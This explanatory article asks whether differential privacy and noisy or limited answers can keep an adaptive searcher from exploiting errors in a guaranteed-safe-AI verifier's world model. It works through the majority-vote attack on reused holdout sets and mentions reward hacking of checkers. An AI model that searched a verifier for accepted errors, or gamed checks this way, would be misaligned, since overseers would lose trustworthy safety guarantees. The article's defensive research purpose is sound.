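# Differential privacy and noisy answers for repeated queries to a trusted model

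## A searcher, a verifier and a limit on what the searcher is told

People often check their work against a stand-in for what they care about. A medical researcher tests a hypothesis on two thousand patients because nobody can test everyone who has the disease, and an engineer tries a braking controller in a simulator before installing it in a car. A single check is usually informative, but someone who queries the same stand-in many times, using each answer to choose the next query, tends to end up with a result that fits the stand-in and fails outside it. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem for datasets, and since the mid-2010s they have built mechanisms that reduce it by limiting what the answers reveal. Some add random noise to each answer. Others round it, reduce it to a single bit, or stop answering once a fixed allowance runs out.

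The same problem could arise in AI safety. Some researchers want an advanced AI system to act only after a separate procedure, the verifier, has checked the proposed action against a mathematical model of the world. The model will contain mistakes, and a searcher, meaning a system that keeps proposing actions until one passes, may find them. Can noise, coarse answers or a limit on the number of queries keep the searcher from finding unsafe proposals that pass?

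### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and it answers queries about what would happen if the system produced a given output. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to work out a proposal's effects, compares them with the specification and returns a quantitative guarantee. Ideally this is a formal proof that the proposal meets the specification, but failing that, it can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

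Their argument for this setup starts from the limits of testing. Testers can find examples of bad behaviour, but if they find none, they may have missed some. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways round its precautions within a day.

Self-driving cars are one of the paper's worked examples. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, with models of the other road users, the weather, the road and the car's own components. Some parts of it come from domain experts and others from data. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of driving rules with an order of priority. The AI system consists of the neural networks that perceive, predict, plan and steer, and the ordinary hardware and software around them.

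The designs in the family differ in strength, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately. A weak world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, while a strong one is a formally verified simplification of the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where humans can read and check the proof. A level 3 verifier fills in a test template at random many times, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Even a perfect proof holds only relative to the world model, so a proposal can still be dangerous if the model is wrong about something that bears on safety.

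In all these designs, the AI system's output reaches the world only after the verifier approves it. What happens after a rejection depends on how the engineers set up the process. The AI system might get only one attempt, or it might get thousands, with a reason given for every rejection.

### Where the proposal stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and its original aim was close to the gate just described. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

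That aim has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team to train specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worth its cost. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reported in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved from machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof. She also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce security proofs for production-grade software and hardware, and the agency dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems.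 The programme ends in late 2027.

So the gate for every powerful AI is further off than it looked in 2024, but work on its components continues. The 2026 thesis still includes world models, specifications and checkable certificates. The tools that Ammann describes would also quickly give searching agents a great many answers. Many agents would explore possible proofs in parallel, and checking would be fast enough to keep up. When a candidate certificate failed, the system would feed the counterexample into the next round of search.

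This generosity is reasonable for a proof checker. Dalrymple argued in the ARIA interview that an AI system would find it much harder to "reward hack" a small trusted proof checker (to earn a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure), because a proof has to cover every case, while a test suite covers only the cases somebody wrote down. The proof still covers only the cases in the world model. Ammann argues that as proof search grows, humans need to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them, which need careful auditing. If the checker is sound, a dangerous proposal can pass only if the specification or the world model is wrong.

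Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this risk in specifications. Engineers often replace a vague notion such as "harm" with a measurable proxy, and a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. They cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. The same reasoning seems to apply to a world model, since a strong planner can exploit wrong predictions just as well as a wrong definition.

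### Searchers, queries and accepted errors

A *searcher* is any person, optimizer or AI agent that makes proposals and uses the answers to choose the next ones. An example is a program that tunes a car's braking controller, submits it to a verifier and uses the answer to tune it again. A searcher doesn't have to be hostile or intelligent, and can work by simple trial and error.

A *query* is a question put to a fixed source of answers, such as "Does controller 17 stop the car before the pedestrian crossing in every modelled wet-road scenario?" An *adaptive query* is one that the searcher chooses based on earlier answers from the same source. If the verifier reports that controller 17 overshot by two metres, and the searcher then submits a version that brakes slightly earlier, the second query is adaptive. It would not be adaptive if the searcher had chosen both controllers beforehand and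 submitted the second regardless of the first answer.

An *accepted error* is a proposal that passes the verifier although it is unsafe or incorrect. Suppose the world model gives the whole road surface one friction value, but the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing are slippery when wet. Controller 203 brakes late, and its last few metres of braking are on the stripes. It passes in the model, but on a real wet road the car slides into the crossing.

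### Samples and what lies behind them

The remaining terms come from statistics. Suppose a carmaker records 2,000 emergency stops on wet roads. Those records are the *dataset*. The *distribution* they came from is the whole range of wet-road stops that could have occurred, with their probabilities. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard setting, in which the analyst has records drawn randomly and independently from a distribution that nobody can observe directly.

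If the car stopped within 50 metres in 1,840 of the 2,000 records, the *empirical mean* for that question is 92 percent. The carmaker wants the *population mean*, which is the corresponding figure for the whole distribution and is perhaps 91 percent. Dwork and colleagues call a request for a population mean a statistical query. The analyst names a function that assigns every possible record a number between 0 and 1 (here, 1 if the car stopped within 50 metres and 0 if it did not) and asks for the function's average over the distribution. Many ordinary quantities, such as the accuracy of a predictive model, are averages of this kind.

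*Overfitting* occurs when a finding matches the dataset better than it matches the distribution. An engineer who tries several hundred rules for predicting long stops may find one that holds in these 2,000 records but will not hold in the next 2,000, such as that cars with registration numbers ending in 7 take longer to stop.

Testing many hypotheses on one sample can produce false findings even when no query is adaptive. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one jelly-bean colour after another for a link with acne until one is statistically significant. If no colour has a real effect and each of twenty independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. Scientists who list the twenty tests beforehand can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each. An adaptive analyst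 can't list the tests beforehand, because the choice of tests depends on the data.

A *holdout set* is the usual protection. The engineer puts 500 of the 2,000 records aside, develops a rule on the other 1,500 and then measures its accuracy on the 500. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that this works because the rule is independent of the held-out records, so its score on them is a valid estimate of its true accuracy. They also explain that reusing the records can remove this independence. If the engineer dislikes the score, adjusts the rule and measures again on the same 500 records, the new rule depends on them, and after enough rounds the engineer has overfitted the holdout set too. A holdout set that guides a search in this way is also called a validation set.

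### The analogy

A reused holdout set and a repeatedly questioned verifier have much in common. Each is a fixed stand-in for something nobody can consult directly, and someone uses its answers to decide what to try next. Set out term by term, the correspondence is this:

| Questioning a dataset | Questioning a verifier |
|---|---|
| The analyst | The searcher |
| The dataset | The world model |
| The distribution behind the dataset | The real world |
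| A statistical query | A proposal submitted for checking |
| The empirical mean | The risk that the verifier computes, or its pass or fail |
| The population mean | The proposal's true risk |
| A finding that holds only in the dataset | An accepted error |
| A mechanism that blurs or rations answers about the data | The same mechanism, placed between verifier and searcher |

The specification appears on neither side of the table. The analogy takes it as correct and puts all the error in the world model.

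The mechanisms in the left-hand column are attractive because they assume little about the person asking. Many of them rest on differential privacy, a property of randomized procedures under which changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. In their work on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues let the analyst use any rule, even a malicious one, to choose each query based on the answers so far. If a guarantee of that kind carried over, it would hold for a searcher far more capable than the people who built the verifier, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

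However, a verifier that passes one catastrophic plan in a thousand may already have failed, while an analyst who draws one false conclusion in a thousand is doing well by the standards of most sciences. A guarantee about averages or typical answers would therefore be worth less for a verifier than for an analyst.

The more serious difficulty is that the verifier's errors may not behave like sampling errors. For a question chosen without sight of the data, the empirical mean of a large random sample is very probably close to the population mean. Some questions do get badly wrong answers, as the registration numbers ending in 7 show, but chance determined which ones when the sample was drawn, and an analyst who cannot inspect the records can find them only through the answers. If the answers reveal little about the particular records, the errors stay hidden. The analogy carries over only if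 the verifier's errors are also rare among proposals chosen without knowledge of the verifier, and the searcher can find them only through the verifier's answers.

Some verifiers clearly meet the condition, at least in part. For example, a level 3 verifier might draw 10,000 random driving scenarios once and test every controller on them. Those scenarios act as a holdout set, and a searcher that keeps submitting controllers can overfit to them just as the engineer overfits to 500 records. The scenario generator may also misrepresent real roads, but that is a separate problem. The condition also partly holds when engineers have estimated a quantity in the world model, such as average stopping distance, from a limited number of measurements.

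The model's error about the slippery stripes is systematic, whereas the stopping-distance estimate has only sampling error. If the model uses one friction value for the whole road, recording another 2,000 stops, or another million, won't correct it. Every controller that brakes late before a crossing benefits from the error, even if its designers never queried the verifier. A searcher that already knows that wet paint is slippery can also guess the gap from a description of the model.

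A calculation in Dalrymple and colleagues shows where the assumption enters. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy (a rule for choosing actions) safe within the model for *n* steps. The policy should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in ten thousand and *n* is a thousand, that probability is about 90 percent. This estimate is sensible for a policy chosen without regard to the model's faults. But a policy may have survived a long search because it operates where the model is wrong, and the model's error rate per step could then be far higher than ε.

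Limiting the verifier's answers might help even when its errors are systematic. A searcher with no information about the stripes has to discover that late braking at crossings passes when it should fail. If the verifier's answers are its only source, fewer or vaguer answers might delay or prevent that discovery. How much they help depends on how often the proposals the searcher would make anyway contain errors that the verifier accepts, and on how much information the searcher has about the world and the model before its first query.

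## How adaptive questions overfit a fixed sample

An analyst can use a modest sample to answer an enormous number of questions accurately, provided that every question is fixed before any data is seen. But even one later question that depends on the earlier answers can get a badly wrong answer from the same sample, because the proof of accuracy assumes that the questions are chosen independently of the sample.

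### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose an engineer has a holdout set of *n* = 10,000 records, each labeled 0 or 1, and wants to know how accurately various classifiers predict the labels. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to any record, including those not yet collected. Its accuracy on the holdout set is an empirical mean, and the engineer wants to know the corresponding population mean.

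Take one classifier that the engineer chose without sight of the holdout set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability that the two accuracies differ by more than some amount τ:

Pr(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²*n*)

Now take *k* such classifiers. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Statisticians call this the union bound, and it holds however closely the classifiers resemble one another. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality to limit the probability that any of the *k* estimates is out by more than τ:

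Pr(any error > τ) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2τ²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability β and solving for τ gives the largest error the engineer need worry about:

τ = √( ln(2*k*/β) / (2*n*) )

With β at 5 percent, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. The limit grows roughly as √((ln *k*)/*n*), so multiplying the number of questions by a thousand adds less than a point.

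### The majority-vote attack

Suppose next that the labels are coin flips. Every classifier then has a true accuracy of exactly 50 percent. An analyst who knows nothing at all can still produce one that scores far better on the holdout set, by a method that Blum and Hardt describe. A slightly stronger version has four steps:

1. Write down *k* random labelings, tossing a coin for the label of every record.
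2. Submit each labeling and note its score, meaning the fraction of holdout labels it matches.
3. Reverse every labeling that scored below one half, swapping its 0s and 1s, so that a score of 49.2 percent becomes 50.8 percent.
4. Give each record the label that most of the *k* labelings now assign to it, and submit the result.

The score of a random labeling is an average of *n* coin flips, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), which is half a percentage point here. After step 3, each labeling scores above one half by the size of its original deviation, whether that deviation was up or down. A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, so the average labeling now scores 1/2 + 0.40/√*n*, or 50.4 percent.

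The vote combines a thousand of these 0.4-point edges. On any one record, a labeling that scores 50.4 percent is right with probability 50.4 percent. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, given the scores, the labelings are right or wrong on that record independently of one another. So about 504 of the 1,000 votes should be right, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 ≈ 15.8. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 500, which is a quarter of a standard deviation under the mean. This happens about 40 percent of the time, so the vote is right on about 60 percent of the holdout records.

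For general *k* and *n*, the expected surplus of right votes is 0.40*k*/√*n*, and dividing it by the standard deviation √*k*/2 gives 0.80√(*k*/*n*). The normal curve has a height of about 0.40 at its centre, so a small shift of that many standard deviations raises the chance of a correct majority by 0.40 times as much:

reported accuracy ≈ 1/2 + 0.40 × 0.80 × √(*k*/*n*) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*)

The exact constant is 1/π. With *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 10,000, √(*k*/*n*) is 0.316 and the formula gives 60.1 percent. The formula is an approximation for *k* well below *n*. At *k* = *n*, it gives 82 percent, while the full normal calculation gives 79 percent.

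The best of the thousand random labelings does much worse than the vote. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best labeling scores around 51.6 percent, which is within the 2.3-point limit for fixed questions.

The details of the vote have a modest effect. Blum and Hardt discard the labelings that score below one half instead of reversing them, which by the same calculation still yields about 57 percent. Feldman and colleagues weight each vote by its labeling's score, which raises the figure to about 62 percent. They prove that no analyst using random labelings can do better if each record's label has to be worked out separately.

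Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack, using 12,000 coin-flip labels, 4,000 of which determined the reported score. That score moved away from the truth as submissions accumulated, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000 labels counted. Scores need only be accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 records, so rounding them to five decimal places doesn't prevent the attack.

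### Why the union bound fails

The analyst could have written down the attack's first thousand labelings in advance, so they are not adaptive and the union bound covers them. Only the final vote depends on earlier answers. If it had been a classifier fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the chance of a ten-point error below one in 10<sup>86</sup>, but the attack produces such an error almost every time.

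The inequality doesn't apply because it describes how one fixed classifier scores across random samples, and here the classifier depends on the sample. A different holdout set would have changed the thousand scores, so the analyst would have reversed different labelings and the vote would have been a different classifier. Each of these possible votes gets an accurate score on nearly every sample, but the attack matches each sample with a vote that scores too well on it.

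A union bound can still cover the final question if it includes every question the analyst might have ended up asking. In the simple vote, the analyst either reverses each labeling or doesn't, so there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible votes. Substituting that number for *k* in the formula for τ gives a limit of about 19 points. The guarantee is valid, and the attack's ten points fall within it, but it isn't very useful.

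An analyst who uses the exact scores has even more possible final questions. Each score can take *n* + 1 values, so Feldman and colleagues count up to (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> sequences of answers, each of which could lead to a different final question. The logarithm of that number is *k* ln(*n* + 1), so the error bound grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with √((ln *k*)/*n*) for fixed questions. The attack shows that the error can grow at this faster rate. A thousand random labelings and one vote are enough to produce a ten-point error, while a fixed list would need about 10<sup>85</sup> questions before the formula for τ allowed an error that large.

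For an adaptive researcher, the jelly-bean problem therefore extends to tests that nobody ran. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues also count all the analyses that the researcher would have run if the data had come out differently. They use Gelman and Loken's name for these analyses, the "garden of forking paths".

Adaptivity does no harm when the analyst chooses from a small enough set. If the engineer must pick from only a million controllers, the 3.0-point limit covers all of them, whatever order they are tested in. Classical learning theory extends this guarantee to infinite sets that are restricted in other ways. The guarantee does not cover the majority vote because the analyst can submit any of 2<sup>10,000</sup> labelings, and a searcher that writes its own controllers has similar freedom.

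### Freedman's paradox

Researchers can make the same mistake with ordinary methods instead of random labelings, and without meaning to cheat. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated data in which the explanatory variables were unrelated to the outcome. As Dwork and colleagues describe it, he fitted an equation to all the variables, dropped those with insignificant t-statistics (estimated effects divided by their standard errors), and fitted the equation again to the rest. The second fit showed significant relationships where none existed.

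Hardt illustrates the paradox with blood pressure and diet, and simple figures show how it works. Suppose a researcher has data on 1,000 patients and 50 foods, none of which affects blood pressure, and keeps the foods that pass a lenient test at the 25 percent level. Twelve or thirteen will pass by chance. The squared t-statistic averages about 1 for an irrelevant food, but about 2.9 among the foods that passed, because only foods with large t-statistics pass.

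The researcher then uses an F-test to check whether the remaining foods jointly explain anything. When the foods are unrelated to one another, the F-statistic is roughly the average of their squared t-statistics. For a dozen foods, a value of 2.9 gives a p-value below 0.001, which most journals would regard as strong evidence. That calculation assumes the researcher chose the dozen foods without looking at these patients.

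Dwork and colleagues give a simpler example in their work on statistical validity. Each record has *d* attributes, all normally distributed around zero, and the analyst wants a weighted sum of them with a high mean. The analyst might naturally check whether each attribute's sample mean is positive or negative, then give the attributes weights of equal size with matching signs. The true mean of any such sum is zero. But if the weights are scaled so that the sum has a standard deviation of 1, its expected sample mean is √(2/π) × √(*d*/*n*). With 1,000 attributes and 10,000 records, that is 0.25, or 25 times the standard error of a sum chosen beforehand. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the vote, and choosing the signs has the same effect as the reversals did there.

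In both examples the analyst adapts only once, by looking at the data, making a selection and asking one more question. Smith and Ullman (2025), in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, class Freedman's procedure as an adaptive algorithm alongside hyperparameter tuning, in which engineers choose a learning algorithm's settings by comparing test scores. Dwork and colleagues modeled their test of Thresholdout, a mechanism for reusing holdout sets, on Freedman's simulation.

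### Why cross-validation does not repair it

Many analysts would use cross-validation here. In the ten-fold version, the analyst divides the records into ten equal parts, trains a classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the ten scores. The average depends less on any one split, but it still comes from the same records.

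Cross-validation has no effect on the majority-vote attack. A random labeling needs no training, so the average of its scores on the ten folds is exactly its score on all 10,000 records.

In the blood-pressure example, cross-validation can miss the overfitting if the researcher screens the foods on all 1,000 patients and cross-validates only the second equation, because every test part has already helped to choose the foods. Repeating the screening from scratch within each set of nine parts would expose the mistake. That works when the whole analysis is a fixed procedure that can be run ten times. It stops working once the researcher sees a disappointing cross-validated score and tries something else, because the new attempt depends on all ten parts. Dwork and colleagues cite studies from 2003 and 2008 on this kind of overfitting.

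Blum and Hardt point out a more basic difficulty with competitions. Participants submit only a list of labels, so the organiser has no algorithm to retrain on a different split. Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing records many times, doesn't help either, because its natural estimate of a submission's accuracy is still the empirical mean.

### Fresh records for every query

The simplest remedy that works is to answer each query with records that weren't used for any earlier answer. An analyst who can't collect more data can divide the sample at the start and use each part once. The earlier answers then contain no information about chance patterns in the new part, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. On 10,000 fresh records, the majority vote would almost certainly score within two percentage points of 50 percent.

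Using fresh records for each query requires much more data. A thousand fixed queries can all share one sample, so a tolerance of 2.3 points requires 10,000 records in total. With fresh records, each query needs its own 10,000, for a total of ten million. If an analyst instead divides the original 10,000 records among the thousand queries, each query gets ten records, and its answer has a standard deviation of about 16 points.

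The analyst can save data by keeping the same sample until a question depends on earlier answers, and only then switching to a new one. The majority vote has two rounds, the random labelings and then the final vote, so two samples of 10,000 would be plenty. The data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but only logarithmically with the number of queries within them. A searcher that adjusts its proposal after every answer has as many rounds as queries, so this method saves it no data.

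Whether it is practical to use new records for each test depends on where the records come from. A carmaker is unlikely to stage ten million emergency stops. A verifier that tests controllers on randomly generated driving scenarios can produce a new batch for each controller, but this takes computing time, and any mistake in the scenario generator will recur in every batch.

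## Differential privacy and why noisy answers stay valid

Fresh records are safe to use because earlier answers contain no information about them. Reusing the same sample is nearly as safe if the earlier answers depend only slightly on each record, because the next question's sample mean will probably still be close to its population mean.

Differential privacy is an exact version of this condition. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing anyone in it. According to *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015), McSherry had noticed its connection with overfitting by 2008. His observation covered only the average error. Dwork and colleagues turned it into a theorem about long adaptive analyses in their work on statistical validity.

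### The definition

Take two datasets, *S* and *S*′, that differ in one record. A randomized algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outputs,

Pr(*A*(*S*) is in *O*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(*A*(*S*′) is in *O*) + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices, and the inequality must hold for every possible dataset. (This ε is unrelated to the world model's error rate, which used the same letter earlier.) With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is 1.105, so an output with a probability of 20 percent on one dataset has a probability between 18.1 and 22.1 percent on the other. Researchers call differential privacy "pure" when δ is zero and "approximate" when it is not. A δ of one in a million roughly means that the e<sup>ε</sup> bound may fail on outputs with a total probability of one in a million.

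Exact answers can't satisfy differential privacy. If a classifier matches 5,040 holdout labels, changing one record may raise the count to 5,041. The probability of answering 5,040 then drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows.

### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

The amount of noise an answer needs depends on the query's *sensitivity*, which is the most the answer can change when one record changes. If a function assigns each record a number between 0 and 1, changing one record moves the function's average over *n* records by at most 1/*n*. For a holdout set of 10,000 records, that is a hundredth of a percentage point.

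The Laplace mechanism computes the exact answer *q*(*S*) and adds a random number *z* from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The density is exp(−|*z*|/*b*)/(2*b*), where *b* sets the width of the curve, and the standard deviation is √2 × *b*. For a query with sensitivity Δ:

answer = *q*(*S*) + *z*, with ε = Δ/*b* and δ = 0

Changing one record shifts the curve sideways by at most Δ. This changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/*b*), which is e<sup>ε</sup>, as the definition requires.

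Suppose a random labeling matches 5,040 of 10,000 holdout labels, an exact score of 50.40 percent, and the engineer sets *b* to one percentage point. If the random draw is −0.83 points, the analyst receives 49.57 percent. The privacy loss for this answer is ε = 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, so changing any one record changes the probability of any reported score by at most about 1 percent.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ instead. A normal curve falls off so fast that, far out in its tails, the ratio between the original curve and the shifted one has no upper limit. The mechanism therefore needs a small δ to cover those rare outputs. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, use this formula for the total cost of *k* such answers, each an average over *n* records:

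ε = ρ + 2√( ρ ln(√(πρ)/δ) ), where ρ = *k*/(2*n*²σ²)

With 10,000 records, σ at one percentage point and δ at one in a million, a single answer from the Gaussian mechanism has a privacy loss ε of about 0.04. That is more than for one answer from the Laplace mechanism, but over a long series of answers the total privacy loss is smaller with the Gaussian mechanism.

Noise of this size weakens the majority-vote attack. The exact scores of the thousand random labelings differ from 50 percent by only 0.4 points on average, so with a point of normal noise on each score, the analyst often reverses the wrong labelings. The final vote now matches about 54.5 percent of the holdout labels, by the same calculation that gave 60 percent for exact scores. Its true accuracy is still 50 percent, so the overfitting falls from ten points to about four and a half. More noise would reduce it further but would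 also make every honest answer less accurate.

### Why the analyst's method does not matter

That calculation applies to one known attack. The proofs cover every possible analyst by relying on post-processing, the property that anything computed from a differentially private output, without using the data again, is differentially private with the same ε and δ.

The privacy guarantee still holds after someone applies a rule *f* to the output. The result falls in a set *O* exactly when the original output falls in the set of values that *f* sends to *O*, and the definition already covers that set. If *f* involves coin flips, the inequality holds for each way the coins can land and therefore also on average.

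An analyst who sees the data only through a private mechanism acts as a rule of this kind, taking in answers and producing a new question. The new question is therefore a differentially private function of the dataset, whether the analyst chose it by guesswork, through years of computation or with the intention of breaking the mechanism. In the formal game that Bassily and colleagues analyse, the analyst picks the distribution that the records come from, and so can know every population mean exactly. The analyst still doesn't know how the sample deviates from those means, and the private answers reveal little about it.

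Statisticians had long linked stability to overfitting, but Dwork and colleagues point out that post-processing does not necessarily preserve the older notions of stability. A procedure for answering questions could be stable in the older sense even if the analyst's procedure for generating new questions from those answers was not.

### Adding up the cost of many answers

Each further answer uses up some privacy, and composition theorems limit the total. They allow the analyst to choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. In the basic version, the parameters add up. If answer *i* is (ε<sub>i</sub>, δ<sub>i</sub>)-differentially private, the whole series is private with

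ε = ε<sub>1</sub> + … + ε<sub>m</sub> and δ = δ<sub>1</sub> + … + δ<sub>m</sub>

For pure differential privacy, the proof works by multiplying probabilities. The probability of a transcript (the full list of questions and answers) is the product of the probabilities of its answers, each given the ones before. Changing one record in the data multiplies the probability of the i-th answer by at most e<sup>ε<sub>i</sub></sup>.

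This total is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer shifts the odds by the maximum amount and in the same direction. Under random noise, some answers make the original dataset look likelier than its neighbour and others do the opposite, so the shifts partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. As Dwork and colleagues state it in their paper on holdout reuse, *m* answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (ε′, *m*δ + δ′)-differentially private, where

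ε′ = √(2*m* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *m*ε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

The extra δ′ allows for the rare walk that goes unusually far. For a thousand Laplace answers at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 10, so one record could change the probability of a transcript by a factor of 22,000. With δ′ at one in a million, advanced composition gives 1.76, a factor of less than 6. For a thousand Gaussian answers with σ at one point, the formula above gives 1.66, with less noise in each answer. Basic composition still gives a smaller total for short series, up to about 28 answers at this δ′.

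An analyst can reduce the noise by a factor of √*m* by asking the same question *m* times and averaging the answers, but the total privacy loss also grows by a factor of about √*m*. If several people query one dataset and share what they learn, all their answers count towards the same total.

### From the sample to the population

So far the argument limits only what the answers reveal about the sample, but the analyst wants to know about the population. By the transfer theorem, if a mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the sample values, those answers are also close to the population values. Both conditions are necessary. A mechanism that answers "50 percent" to every query is perfectly private but tells the analyst nothing. Reporting exact sample means meets the accuracy condition, but without privacy the mechanism is open to the majority-vote attack.

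Jung and colleagues prove the version with the best constants of those compared here. Suppose the whole series of answers is (ε, δ)-differentially private and, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α of its sample value. Then for any positive numbers *c* and *d*, every answer is within

α + (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1) + *c* + 2*d*

of its population value, except with probability at most β/*c* + δ/*d*. The α is the price of the noise, and e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 (about ε when ε is small) is the most that a private analysis can overfit. The terms *c* and *d* are usually tiny, because β and δ can be made very small at little cost.

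For example, suppose an analyst asks a thousand adaptive questions about a million records, and the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With β and δ both at one in 100,000, the largest of the thousand noise terms is below 2.9 points, ε is 0.023 and adds 2.3 points, and *c* and *d* add about 0.1. With 95 percent probability, all thousand answers are within 5.3 points of the truth. With only 10,000 records, the same calculation gives an error limit above 50 points at every noise level, so the guarantee is useless, even though the noisy majority vote overfitted by only 4.5 points. The number of questions a given sample can support depends on these constants.

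### Swapping one record

The core of the proof is a comparison between a record in the sample and a spare record outside it. Bassily and colleagues use it to show that a private analysis can't overfit much on average:

1. Draw *n* records and one spare record independently from the same distribution.
2. Let the analyst question the *n* records through the private mechanism and arrive at a final question *q*, which gives every record a value between 0 and 1.
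3. Pick any record *x* in the sample. If the analyst has overfitted, *q* tends to give *x* a higher value than it would give a record the analysis never used.
4. Replace *x* with the spare and run the whole analysis again. Only one record has changed, so by the definition of privacy, the expected value of *q* at *x* in the original run is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its expected value in the new run, plus δ.
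5. In the new run, *x* is the unused record. It is an independent draw from the distribution, so the expected value of *q* at *x* is just the expected population mean of *q*.
6. The same holds for every record in the sample. On average, then, the sample mean of *q* exceeds its population mean by at most e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + δ. A similar argument limits the gap in the other direction.

The majority-vote attack fails this test when scores are exact, because the vote is right on about 60 percent of the sample and 50 percent of other records. If the whole analysis had been private with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, the vote could have been right on at most 52.6 percent of the sample.

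### From average error to reliable answers

The average error can be small even when some errors are very large, because the large errors may be rare or may have opposite signs and cancel. The three versions of the theorem differ mainly in how they handle these two cases.

Dwork and colleagues compare the higher moments of the sample mean (the averages of its square, its cube and so on) with those it would have on fresh data. Swapping *k* records changes the *k*th moment by a factor of at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>, and limiting the high moments makes large errors unlikely. This works well for pure privacy, but for approximate privacy their theorem requires an extremely small δ, about 10<sup>−176</sup> to keep the sample mean of one question within five points of its population mean with 95 percent probability.

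The proof by Bassily and colleagues uses an imaginary "monitor" that runs the same analyst and mechanism on many separate datasets. The monitor is given the true distribution, so it can pick out the worst answer from all the runs. If a single run had a 5 percent chance of producing a badly wrong answer, the monitor would have about a 64 percent chance of finding one over twenty runs. Changing one record affects only one run, and everything the monitor does afterwards is post-processing, so the monitor is as private as the mechanism. It would therefore be a private algorithm that usually finds an overfitted question, which an extended form of the swapping argument rules out.

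This covers all the questions in a series at once. For the same five points and 95 percent, a δ of about 8 in 100,000 is enough. It also extends the theorem from averages to any query with low sensitivity, such as the error rate of the best small decision tree for the data. However, the constants are poor. For averages, the theorem as stated requires ε to be at most 1/64 of the error the analyst will tolerate.

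Jung and colleagues remove most of that loss with a different thought experiment. They imagine discarding the dataset after the last answer and drawing a replacement from all the datasets that could have produced the transcript, weighted by how likely each one is given the transcript. To someone who has seen only the transcript, the replacement and the original are statistically indistinguishable. Since the answers are close to the original's sample means with high probability, they are close to the replacement's with the same probability. But the replacement is drawn after the answers are fixed, so the answers can be reliably close to its sample means only if they are close to the average of those means over all possible replacements.

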